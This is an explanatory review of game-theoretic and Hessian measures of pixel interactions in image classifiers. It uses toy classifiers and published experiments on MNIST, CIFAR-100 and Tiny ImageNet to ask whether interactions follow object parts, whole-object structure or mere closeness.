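# Do interactions between image pixels in a classifier follow object parts or the structure of the whole object?

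## What an interaction between pixels is, and what would show that it follows a part or a whole

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfinch", "bicycle" or "face". Much of the research on explaining classifiers tries to measure how much each region of an image contributed to a score. This is easy if the contributions add up, but often they don't. A patch showing a beak may raise the "goldfinch" score a lot when an eye is visible beside it, but hardly at all when the eye is covered. Researchers call this an interaction, meaning that the two regions together change the output by more or less than the sum of their separate changes.

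Interactions between pixels might reveal what a network has learned about objects. Strong interactions could link pixels within a single part, meaning a region people name as a component of an object, such as an eye, a wheel or a beak. They could instead link pixels in different parts and reflect the object's global structure, meaning its outline and the arrangement of its parts. Or they could mostly link pixels that are close together or on the same edge, and carry little information about objects. Telling these possibilities apart requires a measure of interaction, and the several measures in the literature can disagree about how large an interaction is and even whether it exists.

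### Scoring a partly hidden picture

Most of the measures come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how players might divide a reward they earn together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, treat a network's input variables as the players and its output as the reward. For an image, the players are regions numbered 1 to n, which form the set N. The value function v(S) is the classifier's output for one class when only the regions in the set S are visible.

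A network has no input value that means "this region is absent", so experimenters imitate absence by masking the region, which means overwriting it with an uninformative baseline. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) mentions zero and the mean over different inputs as common baselines. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean value of each colour channel. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which deals with classifiers for very large images, replaces each masked pixel with the mean of its cell in a 16-by-16 grid, which removes the detail but keeps the rough colour layout. None of these is the same as absence. If a region already matches its baseline, masking it changes nothing, so every interaction that involves it is 0, however much the region matters to a person looking at the picture.

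Experimenters also have to choose the size of a region. Using single pixels quickly becomes impractical, because n regions have 2ⁿ subsets and each subset needs its own pass through the network. Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs*, divided each image into a 32-by-32 grid, and even those 1,024 cells form 523,776 pairs. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on finding sets of pixels that act together, calls the game-theoretic indices impractical at image scale for this reason. It also argues that measures on patches lose detail about how individual pixels depend on each other. Both objections seem right, and no region size avoids both problems.

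### Three toy classifiers

Take two regions i and j, and a context S, meaning the other regions that stay visible during the measurement. The interaction of i and j in that context is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(S)=\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\big]-\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The interaction between regions i and j is the effect of uncovering i when j is visible, minus the same effect when j is masked. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes it as the discrete equivalent of a second derivative. A positive value means synergy (the regions' joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects), and a negative value means redundancy (one region can stand in for the other).

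Suppose a picture of a face has three regions, the left eye L, the right eye R and the mouth M. Three classifiers each score the face 5 when everything is visible and 0 when everything is masked.

Classifier A adds 2 for L, 2 for R and 1 for M. With the mouth visible, the interaction between the eyes is 5 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 0. With the mouth masked, it is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The interactions between the other pairs are also 0.

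Classifier B gives a score of 5 if all three regions are visible and 0 otherwise. With M masked, the score is always 0, so the interaction between the eyes is 0. With M visible, the interaction is 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, in which the interaction between two eyes depends on the rest of the face. Chen and colleagues use an eye, a nose and a mouth, where masking any one patch removes the joint effect of all three. Both examples are illustrations, and whether trained networks behave like B would have to be measured.

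Classifier C outputs 5 if either eye is visible and 0 otherwise, regardless of the mouth. The interaction between the eyes is therefore 5 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −5. Cheng and colleagues describe pixels with a negative interaction as conflicting, which would be misleading here because each eye on its own is good evidence for a face. The interaction is negative only because the second eye adds nothing to the first. Dhamdhere and colleagues found many features that substitute for each other in this way in a model of house prices, and suspected that correlation between the features was the cause. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also correlated, so many of them may be redundant too.

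B and C work very differently, but taking absolute values makes them look alike on the full image, where the mouth is visible and the interaction between the eyes is 5 for B and −5 for C. Published experiments take absolute values. Singhvi and colleagues divide the norm of the second difference by the norm of the full output, which gives 1 for both B and C on this image. Cheng and colleagues average the interaction over contexts of one size and take the absolute value of the average. With the mouth masked, their measure would still separate the two classifiers, at 0 for B and 5 for C. A report of "strong interaction between the eyes" on such a scale could mean either that the score depends on having both eyes or that one eye is enough.

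The sign of an interaction also depends on the choice of output. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* uses the logit, the raw class score before conversion to a probability. If classifier A's score is a logit and we convert it to a probability with the logistic function, the face gets 0.993 with everything visible, 0.953 with one eye masked and 0.731 with both masked, so the interaction between the eyes is −0.18. The classifier hasn't changed, but a probability close to 1 can barely rise further. Redundancy on a probability scale is therefore weaker evidence about a classifier than redundancy on logits.

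### From one context to many

A pair of regions has 2ⁿ⁻² possible contexts, and a single number for the pair has to combine them somehow. The oldest recipe builds on the Shapley value, which is a region's average contribution to the output over all orders in which one can reveal the regions. The Shapley interaction index, in the general form that Grabisch and Roubens gave it in 1999, extends the idea to pairs:

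$$I(i,j)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\;\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

The weights come from merging i and j into one artificial region, revealing all the regions in random order, and measuring the interaction in the context of the regions revealed before the merged pair. Every context size from 0 to n − 2 is equally likely. For the eyes under classifier B, the mouth is revealed before the eyes half the time, so the index is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5.

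The Shapley Taylor interaction index (STII), which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, divides the output among single regions and groups of regions up to a chosen size. If that size is two, a single region gets v({i}) − v(∅), its effect on an otherwise masked image, and a pair gets

$$\mathrm{STII}(i,j)=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{\Delta_{ij}v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}.$$

Here i and j stay separate in the random order, and the context consists of the regions that come before both of them. The mouth comes before both eyes in a third of all orders, so the pair of eyes gets 5/3 under classifier B. Each of the other two pairs also gets 5/3, so the total is 5, the full output. Under the Shapley interaction index, the three pairs total 7.5, which is 50% more than the output. *Faith-Shap* (2022), which proposes another index of this family, calls this failure to sum to the output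 a critical caveat of the Shapley interaction index.

STII divides up the output, but the total weight it gives to all contexts of size t is proportional to n − 1 − t, so nearly blank images count most and nearly complete ones hardly at all. Singhvi and colleagues use the name STII for a different quantity, the absolute, rescaled difference described in the previous section, which does not divide up the output.

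The Harsanyi dividend gives up on pairs as the basic unit. It assigns a number to every set of regions, namely the effect that appears only when every region in the set is visible. *INTER* (2025), a paper on hallucination in models that handle both images and text, writes it as an alternating sum:

$$D(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) explains a set's dividend as the benefit its variables produce together beyond what they achieve singly or in smaller patterns. The dividends of all non-empty sets sum to v(N) − v(∅). Classifier B has one non-zero dividend, 5 for the set {L, R, M}. Classifier A has three, one for each region. Classifier C has 5 for each eye and −5 for the pair. Of all the measures, dividends come closest to a direct description of the rule each toy classifier follows.

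The other indices can be calculated by adding up shares of the dividends. Chen and colleagues restate Harsanyi's result that if each set of t regions divides its dividend equally, so that each region gets 1/t, a region's Shapley value is the sum of its shares from all the sets it belongs to. When a set has two or more regions, STII for pairs splits the dividend equally among the pairs in the set, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/(t − 1) of the dividend.

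Suppose a pattern needs ten regions spread across an object. Each of its 45 pairs gets 1/45 of the effect under STII and 1/9 under the Shapley interaction index. If a pattern needs only two neighbouring patches, that one pair gets the whole effect. Because the indices divide effects this way, a list of a classifier's strongest pairs tends to favour small patterns, whatever the image. The absence of long-range pairs from such a list is therefore weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use the whole object.

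Averaging can also hide an interaction completely. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a function that returns 1 when at least half of the features are present, so with three features, any two are enough. The interaction between any pair is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index weights these two cases equally and gives 0 for every pair, even though the output depends entirely on how the features combine. STII weights the cases unequally and gives 1/3.

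The input Hessian does without masking. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the output f with respect to pairs of pixels,

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j},$$

evaluated at the image itself. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, describe an entry as the effect of an infinitesimal change in both pixels at once, and they keep its sign. The game-theoretic measures compare a region with its absence; the Hessian compares a pixel with a slightly different shade of itself. To put the toy classifiers through it, let each region fade smoothly from 0 (masked) to 1 (visible). B becomes 5·x_L·x_R·x_M, and its entry for the two eyes is 5·x_M. C becomes 5(x_L + x_R − x_L·x_R), with an entry of −5, and the entry for A is 0.

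Popular families of classifier such as ResNet and VGG use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. A network of such units is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. For example, a single unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when either or both are 0. Masking therefore gives an interaction of 1 between the inputs, but the second derivative is zero everywhere except where x₁ + x₂ = 1. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces each ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus before differentiating. Torop and colleagues instead smooth the output of the whole network with a Gaussian and estimate the Hessian of the smoothed function from gradients at randomly perturbed copies of the image. With both methods, the interactions depend on how much smoothing is chosen.

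The values for the two eyes show how far the measures can drift apart on a face with three regions:

| Measure for the eyes L and R | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction, mouth masked | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Interaction, mouth visible | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0 | 5/2 | −5 |
| STII for pairs | 0 | 5/3 | −5 |
| Harsanyi dividend of {L, R} | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Hessian entry, smooth version, all visible | 0 | 5 | −5 |

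### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose someone has labelled the parts of the object in every test image. Two regions can then be in the same part or in different parts of the object, or at least one of them can be outside it.

If interactions follow parts, pairs of pixels inside one part should interact more strongly than pairs the same distance apart that span two parts. If they follow global structure, pairs in different parts of one object should interact more strongly than pairs the same distance apart that are not both on the object. Both predictions could hold for the same classifier. If interactions follow neither, their strengths are explained by closeness and low-level image features, such as edges, contrast and texture, and part labels should make no difference once those are equal.

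The toy classifiers give a feel for the test once the regions are smaller than the parts. Cut each eye into two halves, and let an eye count as visible only if both halves are. Add a patch of background that has no effect on the score. With the rest of the image visible, the interactions are as follows:

| Pair of regions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one eye | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Half of one eye and half of the other | 0 | 5 | −5 |
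| Half of an eye and the background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Classifier A had no interactions when each eye was a single region, but with the eyes split into halves it matches the part hypothesis. An experiment whose patches are as big as the parts cannot find interactions inside them. In classifier B, all these pairs on the face interact equally, which matches the global hypothesis. Classifier C is an eye detector and uses no relation between parts, yet its cross-part pairs have the strongest interactions in the image in absolute value. The halves of one eye show no interaction because the other eye makes up for any loss. If the other eye is masked, their interaction is 5. If an experiment discarded the sign, C would look like evidence for global structure.

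Comparing pairs on the object with pairs off it can also mislead, because a region that has no effect on the score interacts with nothing. Any classifier that relies more on the object than on the background will therefore tend to show larger interactions on the object. The comparison is informative only if the background regions also affect the score, preferably about as much as the object regions do.

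Distances have to match because two regions in the same part are, on average, closer together than two regions in different parts. If interactions weaken with distance for any reason, same-part pairs will show stronger interactions on average. In their 2024 experiments on image classifiers, Singhvi and colleagues found that interactions do weaken with distance. Strength was so closely tied to distance that they compared pairs of pixels only at equal Manhattan distance (horizontal plus vertical steps).

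*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for the matched comparison, though it studies text. It measured interactions between words in the language models GPT-2 and BERT, and again found that they fall with distance. The researchers therefore sorted word pairs by distance, and by how far each pair was from the word the model had to predict. Pairs inside one fixed expression interacted more than the average pair at the same distance. Some of these expressions are idioms such as "close call", where the words lose their ordinary meaning. In others, such as "near miss", the words keep their meaning and merely occur together often. The idioms had higher interactions, so frequent co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation. A similar test for images would compare an eye or a wheel with a blob of the same size and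 similar texture that nobody would call a part.

All of this requires part labels. Singhvi and colleagues used labels for edge, foreground and background, which are not enough because two foreground pixels may lie in the same part or in different parts. Interaction order, the number of regions in the context, can't replace part labels either. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links high order to global dependencies across parts, but the interaction between two adjacent patches inside one eye also has a high order whenever most of the picture is visible.

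Patches can be hard to label by part because patches on a regular grid often cover bits of two parts. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (2026) examined 26,459 patches on objects, using features from DINO, a vision network trained without class labels. Patches closer to a part boundary tended to match their best-fitting part by a smaller margin over the next best, with a moderate correlation of 0.36 between distance from the boundary and that margin. Cross-part pairs at short distances exist only near boundaries, so the pairs most needed for a distance-matched test have the least reliable labels. Many part boundaries are also visible edges, which should matter by themselves under the low-level hypothesis. A careful test would leave out the mixed patches and match pairs on edge strength as well as distance.

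Even synergy between parts does not show that their arrangement matters. A version of classifier B that looked for two eyes and a mouth anywhere in the picture would have the same interactions on a face with the mouth above the eyes as on a normal face. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) treats the whole as the relationships between parts. Masking alone cannot show whether a classifier uses those relationships or only checks that all the parts are present, so a test also has to move the parts.

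## Single pixels in digits and small photographs: closeness and edges

In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, a March 2024 preprint mostly about language and speech, Singhvi and colleagues also measured interactions between single pixels. The short section on images compares pixels on the edge of an object with pixels elsewhere on the object and in the background. The comparison is based on the idea that edges carry an object's shape, while the areas between them carry its texture.

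The MNIST dataset contains handwritten digits in white on black, 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-100 contains colour photographs of 100 kinds of things, 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers took 100 images from each dataset and ran them through pretrained vision transformers from Hugging Face, a website for sharing trained models. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Attention then updates each token with a weighted mix of information from the others.

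The score for a pair of pixels is the unsigned, rescaled second difference described in the previous section, with each colour channel's mean as the baseline. The researchers standardised the outputs within each image because some images show stronger interactions overall than others.

They don't make it entirely clear which contexts they used. The four terms in their formula are written as Shapley values, which would mean averaging over many partly masked pictures. But they don't describe how they sampled contexts for images, or say that they did, and their one worked example masks two pixels in an otherwise complete photograph. If that example is typical, almost the whole picture was visible in every measurement.

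### A heatmap of local interactions

The first experiment scores each pixel by its average interaction with the 24 other pixels in the five-by-five square around it. Colouring each pixel by its score produces a heatmap the size of the original picture. Using only close neighbours also keeps the computation manageable, since only 11,346 pairs in a CIFAR-100 image are this close together, about 2% of the total.

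Pixels on edges had much lower averages than pixels in the object or the background, and the heatmap looked like a rough copy of the picture. Inside the object, the average rose with distance from the nearest edge.

Singhvi and colleagues explain this as camouflage. Image compression often leaves small blemishes around sharp edges, so a wrong pixel there looks like one more blemish and doesn't change what the patch appears to show. A wrong pixel in the middle of a smooth area might look like a new detail. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also conclude that individual pixels near a boundary have little influence on the meaning of their surroundings. A low interaction doesn't show this, because in toy classifier A both eyes mattered but did not interact. If the camouflage explanation is right, masking a single edge pixel should barely change the output, and the measurements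 already include the outputs needed to check this.

The masking itself could also produce the dark edges. When masking changes two pixels only slightly, their interaction is roughly

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j,$$

where H is the input Hessian and δ is the amount by which masking changes each pixel. Imagine a bright object with brightness 0.8 on a dark background of 0.2, and a baseline of 0.5. Masking changes every object pixel and every background pixel by 0.3. A pixel halfway across the edge has a brightness of 0.5 already, so masking leaves it alone and all its interactions are 0, even if the classifier depends heavily on that edge. Real photographs are messier, but brightness does tend to pass through middling values at an edge, and the mean is usually a middling value. A fair comparison would match edge pixels with other pixels that masking changes by the same amount.

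This can't be the whole explanation for digits. The mean brightness in MNIST is about 0.13 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so replacing a pixel with the mean changes a black background pixel by 0.13 and a fully white one by 0.87. If the Hessian were the same everywhere, pairs in the background would have the weakest interactions, about 1/45 as strong as those between white pixels, so low interactions at the edges of digits would need some other cause.

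The researchers tried two other baselines. They rejected a blurred version of the picture because the replacement value then depends on the pixel's surroundings, and they report that setting pixels to zero gave similar results to the mean. As they point out, zero is black, so masking a background pixel in MNIST changes nothing. Its interactions are then exactly 0, and no edge pixel can score lower. The zero and mean baselines therefore can't both have shown that edges interact less than the background in digits.

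Their worked example shows a different problem with masking. The classifier correctly labels a CIFAR-100 photograph as a skunk. Changing either of two pixels to the baseline makes it predict a mouse, but changing both brings back the skunk. The researchers suspect that a single black pixel on the fur looks like an eye. This is possible because a body part can be one pixel in size at this resolution. Suppose the skunk score is 3 for the original picture, 1 with either pixel changed and 3 with both changed. The interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 4, which is larger than the score itself. Masking probably caused this interaction by creating a false eye, although it would usually be read as strong synergy between two bits of fur.

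### Edge pixels and their partners

The second experiment controls for distance. Each pair contains an edge pixel and a second pixel, which can be edge, foreground or background. Singhvi and colleagues grouped the pairs by Manhattan distance and by the second pixel's type, averaged the scores in each group, and drew one curve for each type. They estimated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times with replacement and measuring how much the average varies. CIFAR-100 has class labels but no object outlines, and the researchers don't explain how they decided which pixels were edge, foreground or background.

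All the curves fall as distance grows. In both datasets, edge pixels interact most with foreground pixels at short distances. At longer distances, the three types of partner pixel give similar values.

This result is consistent with the heatmap, where edge pixels had the weakest interactions with their neighbours. The heatmap compares edge pixels with other pixels, while the curves compare edge pixels' interactions with different partners. An edge pixel can have weak interactions overall and still have its strongest ones with the foreground.

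The researchers suggest that the model uses nearby foreground pixels to locate the boundary. In the MNIST digits, the choice of baseline could also explain the preference for foreground pixels. The digits are white on black, so masking changes a fully white partner pixel nearly seven times as much as a black one. With the same Hessian entry, the interaction would also be nearly seven times as large. The preference for foreground pixels in MNIST is therefore weak evidence that the model uses them to locate the boundary.

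CIFAR-100 is more interesting because objects in photographs can be lighter or darker than their backgrounds. Closeness alone gives no reason for pixels on the object's side of an edge to interact more than those on the background side. But the background may matter less to the class score, and the researchers didn't match foreground and background pixels by their individual effects.

The researchers go furthest beyond their data when they suggest, in the introduction, that other interactions take over at longer distances, "such as the edge-edge interactions that determine the shape of an edge overall". If so, the edge-to-edge curve should stay above the other two as distance grows, or at least fall more slowly, but the three curves come together. An edge pixel interacts about as much with a distant patch of sky as with the far side of the object, so these measurements don't support a special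 role for distant edges.

These single-pixel results don't show that the model ignores shape. Masking two pixels of a handwritten 8 leaves both loops almost intact. A classifier that recognised the 8 by its loops should tolerate the loss, which would make the measured interaction small. To test whether distant stretches of an outline work together, an experimenter would need to mask whole stretches.

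*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) comes closer to such a test, though with a different measurement. It examines DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer that divides a 224-by-224 image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within a Manhattan distance of one or two, and in the other, only to patches beyond that distance. Restricting attention to nearby patches lowered the model's score for recognising objects by the arrangement of their parts, most of all in the middle layers. A transformer that started with a lower score depended less on long-range attention.

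This makes it likely that distant regions work together in some transformers when the arrangement matters. It doesn't support the claim about edges, because the restriction blocked exchanges between all distant patches, whether or not they contained an edge. Attention is also an internal step, and two patches can exchange information without interacting in the output.

The pixel experiments can't test the part hypothesis, because Singhvi and colleagues labelled no parts, and it isn't obvious what the parts of a handwritten 7 would be. Where an eye is only one pixel in size, it contains no pairs of pixels to measure. The global hypothesis predicts that distant pairs on the object should interact more than equally distant pairs that include the background. The curves show that they don't, but this counts only slightly against the hypothesis, because two missing pixels do little to disturb an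 outline. Closeness is the clearest pattern in the data, but the way the model is built makes that pattern hard to interpret.

### How the patch grid could favour close pixels

When two pixels lie in the same patch, they enter the transformer as part of one token. The conversion from pixels to token is linear, so it creates no interaction, but the first layer applies non-linear operations to that token, which can make the two pixels interact. Pixels in different patches can interact only after attention combines their information. Same-patch pairs might therefore interact more strongly because of where the grid falls, regardless of what the picture shows.

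How far this effect could reach depends on the patch size, but Singhvi and colleagues don't give the patch size, the input resolution or the exact models. Some models on Hugging Face give an idea of the likely values, though nothing confirms that the experiments used any of them. *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)* takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts them into patches of 16 by 16. *vit-base-mnist* is a version of this model trained further on MNIST, where it reaches 99.5% accuracy. edadaltocg (2023) uploaded a CIFAR-100 counterpart, *vit_base_patch16_224_in21k_ft_cifar100*, about a year before the preprint appeared.

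If the experiments used a model of this kind, the pictures had to be enlarged first. An MNIST digit grows by a factor of 8, so each patch covers 2 by 2 original pixels. A CIFAR-100 photograph grows by a factor of 7, so each patch covers about 2.3 by 2.3.

On the MNIST grid, simple counting gives the share of pairs that fall in the same patch:

| Manhattan distance in original pixels | Pairs in the same patch |
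|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 or more | 0% |

If pairs of pixels in the same patch interact more strongly, the average interaction would drop steeply over the first two steps of distance and then level off, even if distance itself had no effect. The drop might extend slightly further in practice, because enlarging a picture usually blends neighbouring pixels, so masking one pixel can also change the next patch. In a model that worked on the original pictures with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, two pixels in the same patch could be up to 6 steps apart.

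The grid can't easily explain the other findings. Only 3 of the 24 neighbours in the heatmap share a patch with the central pixel, and the grid is laid out the same way over edges, foreground and background. Edge–foreground and edge–background pairs at the same distance should therefore share a patch about equally often, so the difference between them needs another cause. With 2-by-2 blocks, any decline well beyond the first few pixels also needs another cause.

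A simple check would be to shift each picture by one pixel and repeat the measurement. Interactions that come from the picture would move with it, while those that come from the grid would stay in place. Another option is to use a transformer without patches. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes one in which every pixel is its own token, and compares it with a similar model that uses 2-by-2 patches. In the early layers, the pixel model attended more to small groups of nearby pixels than the patch model did, so a preference for close pixels can evidently develop without a grid. This makes it less likely that the grid alone explains the distance curves, although nobody has measured output interactions in the pixel model.

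### Later versions and larger pictures

The image experiments appear in only one version of Singhvi and colleagues' work. The abstract of an earlier version, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, mentions only language models. The version in the proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, covers language and speech but not images.

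One of the language results changed direction between the two later versions. In the preprint, interactions followed sentence structure more closely in BERT, which fills in missing words, than in GPT-2, which predicts the next word. In the ACL paper, Singhvi and colleagues found a consistent relationship in GPT-2 and a mixed one in BERT. They also shortened the text samples from 50 tokens to 20 and added a description of how they sampled contexts. In both versions, interaction declines with distance. The reversal doesn't show that the image results are wrong, but it is a reason to want a second measurement before relying on the finer ones, such as the finding that edge pixels interact more with the foreground.

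No replication on larger images seems to exist. The closest studies assume the effect of distance instead of testing it. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) tests networks on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, but considers only pairs of patches within a radius of two patches, on the grounds that interactions are usually stronger between neighbours. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022) used the same restriction in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, sampling 200 pairs of patches from each of fifty ImageNet pictures and measuring each pair in 100 random contexts of each size. Because neither study sampled distant pairs, neither can show how quickly interactions weaken with distance across a full-sized photograph.

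*Visualizing and Understanding Patch Interactions in Vision Transformer* (2022) considers all pairs of patches and reports that the patches most relevant to a given patch tend to be related to it in meaning. But its "interactions" are attention weights, so it isn't a replication either.

Sumiyasu and colleagues measured the sign of interactions as well as their strength in two convolutional networks, which build up their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and two vision transformers. All four models showed a similar pattern of absolute strength across context sizes, but the patterns differed when the sign was included. In nearly blank pictures, for example, the middle half of the interactions was entirely positive for the transformer Swin-T but ranged from negative to positive for the convolutional network ResNet-18. The strong short-range interactions in MNIST and CIFAR-100 could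 likewise be synergy, redundancy or a mixture that varies from model to model.

They also mapped the strongest pairs in a photograph of a shark. Most of the strongly positive pairs lay on the shark's body, and most of the pairs with almost no interaction lay in the sea. This resembles the preference for foreground in the smaller pictures and has the same weakness, because patches of open water may have little effect on the "shark" score anyway. All the pairs were also close together, so the cluster on the body could reflect its texture, parts or outline.

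## Bird heads, textures and the number of pixels that must cooperate

The strongest pairs in the shark photograph were close neighbours, so their positions couldn't show whether the network was using a texture, a part or an outline. Cheng and colleagues instead measured how much of the rest of a picture has to be visible before two regions interact. They took interactions that need a lot of the rest of the picture as a sign that the network has learned a large-scale pattern.

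### Interaction order

The interaction of order m between regions i and j is their average interaction over all contexts of exactly m other regions:

$$I^{(m)}(i,j)=\mathbb{E}_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\},\,|S|=m}\big[\Delta_{ij}v(S)\big].$$

Order 0 means that the rest of the picture stays hidden, and order n − 2, the highest, means that all of it stays visible. The Shapley interaction index is the plain average over the n − 1 possible orders:

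$$I(i,j)=\frac{I^{(0)}(i,j)+I^{(1)}(i,j)+\dots+I^{(n-2)}(i,j)}{n-1}.$$

With three regions there are only two orders, because the third region is either hidden (order 0) or visible (order 1). Looking at each order separately can reveal differences that are lost in the average, such as the opposite interactions that cancelled out in the earlier example where any two of three features were enough.

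To summarise a whole network, Cheng and colleagues average the absolute value of the order-m interaction over pairs and images. In most comparisons they also divide by the mean strength across orders. If high orders gain strength, the normalised values for the other orders therefore fall, even if their strength before normalisation is unchanged.

### Whole heads and partial heads

For their central test, Cheng and colleagues built two datasets from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. In the first, they pasted a whole bird's head onto some pictures and part of a head onto others. In the second, they pasted a head onto some pictures and left the others without one. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks to tell the two groups of pictures in each dataset apart, repeating the training several times with different random starting weights. The networks that had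 to tell whole heads from partial ones had relatively stronger high-order interactions, and the results varied little between runs.

The researchers explain that the first task forces a network to memorise the whole head, which takes many pixels working together, while a beak or an eye is enough for the second. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose the head covers ten cells of a fine grid, and the score is always either 5 or 0. Take two of the ten cells, and let every other cell in the picture be visible with the same probability, which is nearly the same as drawing contexts of one size. The average interaction between the two cells depends on the classifier's rule:

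| What a score of 5 requires | 0% of other cells visible | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten cells | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 2.15 | 5 |
| Any one of the ten | −5 | −2.15 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Any five of the ten | 0 | 0.14 | −0.27 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Just the two cells measured | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

To tell whole heads from partial ones, a classifier needs something like the first rule, which has strong interactions only at high orders. To tell whether an image contains a head at all, it needs something like the second rule, which has strong interactions only at low orders.

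The measurement also suits the first task unusually well, because masking a few cells of a whole head turns it into a partial head, which belongs to the opposite class. In the second task, a head with a few cells masked is still a head. It is therefore unsurprising that the first task produced more high-order interactions.

The experiment shows that interactions depend on the task, because the same beaks and eyes led to more or fewer high-order interactions depending on what the network had to decide. The head was the whole object in these pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network that has to name a bird species relies on interactions within the head or on the arrangement of the head, wings and tail.

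### Order and distance

The calculation above doesn't use the positions of the cells, so ten adjacent cells inside one eye give the same values as ten cells scattered from beak to tail. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless describe low-order interactions as local and high-order ones as global.

The last row of the table is an even bigger problem for this reading, because a pattern of only two cells, such as a short piece of edge, has its full interaction at every order, including the highest. This happens because the interaction of i and j in a context S is the sum of the Harsanyi dividends of every set that contains both i and j and otherwise only regions from S. Adding regions to the context brings in larger sets but keeps all the smaller ones, so a strong high-order interaction can come entirely from a small set. If the interaction changes from low to high orders, larger sets are involved,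 but they can still be compact.

Low-order interactions aren't necessarily local either. Cheng and colleagues used a grid of 1,024 cells, so a context of 5% contains 51 cells drawn at random from the whole picture.

Order is also distinct from distance in real networks. If Singhvi and colleagues masked only the pair, as in their worked example, their single-pixel interactions have the highest possible order, yet they weaken as the pixels get farther apart.

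Cheng and colleagues remark that high-order interactions can be seen as simple. They are measured by removing a few pixels from a nearly complete picture and recording how much this damages the overall pattern. Listing a few missing pixels is as easy as listing a few visible ones, which is how Cheng and colleagues explain why networks learn stronger high-order interactions than middle-order ones.

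*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* makes clear that low and high orders describe the same pair in different contexts. Its illustration marks a pair of regions on a bird's head with 2, then 10, then 20 other patches visible. The paper says high-order interactions capture "global, long-range" relations, even though the pair in the illustration stays in the same place.

### Textures, noise and wrong labels

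Cheng and colleagues also link low orders to simple local textures, and middle orders to more complex textures and shapes. They tested this on KTH-TIPS-2b, a set of photographs of materials in 11 texture classes. They merged images from every pair of classes to make 55 new classes, for a total of 66, and then from every group of three to make another 165, for a total of 231. They trained ResNets with 34, 50 and 101 layers on each version. As the number of classes grew, the middle orders became relatively weaker.

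This result fits poorly with the researchers' view that middle-order interactions capture the subtle differences between similar textures, because a finer classification should need more of them. They argue that a stricter task removes ambiguous combinations of pixels and leaves only a few precise ones. That is possible, but they could have explained an increase in these interactions just as easily, so the experiment is a weak test of their view.

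To compare textures with objects, they then trained ResNets on the 66 texture classes and on the 30 largest classes of Caltech 101, a set of object photographs, with and without random noise in the training images. Noise changed the distribution of interaction strength across orders more for textures than for objects. The researchers conclude that networks have more freedom in encoding textures than objects. A network can treat marble as many small patches or a few larger ones, but it represents a bicycle through middle-sized components such as the frame.

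The bicycle example comes closest to supporting the part hypothesis, but the experiment has no labels for frames or other parts, so it can't show that interactions are stronger inside them. Noise in individual pixels also tends to damage fine texture more than outlines, which could explain the result without any difference in freedom.

Their experiment with wrong labels shows more about what high orders mean. They added slight noise to between 50 and 300 training images from Tiny ImageNet, or between 30 and 90 from Caltech 101, and gave them random labels. A ResNet-18 can only match these labels by memorising the images. When more than 80% of the other regions were visible, the average interaction was more positive for these images than for normal ones, and positive interactions made up a larger share of the total strength.

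High-order interactions also appear when a network memorises particular pictures with random labels. These labels have nothing to do with the structure of the object, so high-order interactions can't be specific to global structure.

### Hourglasses, mountain bikes and mergansers

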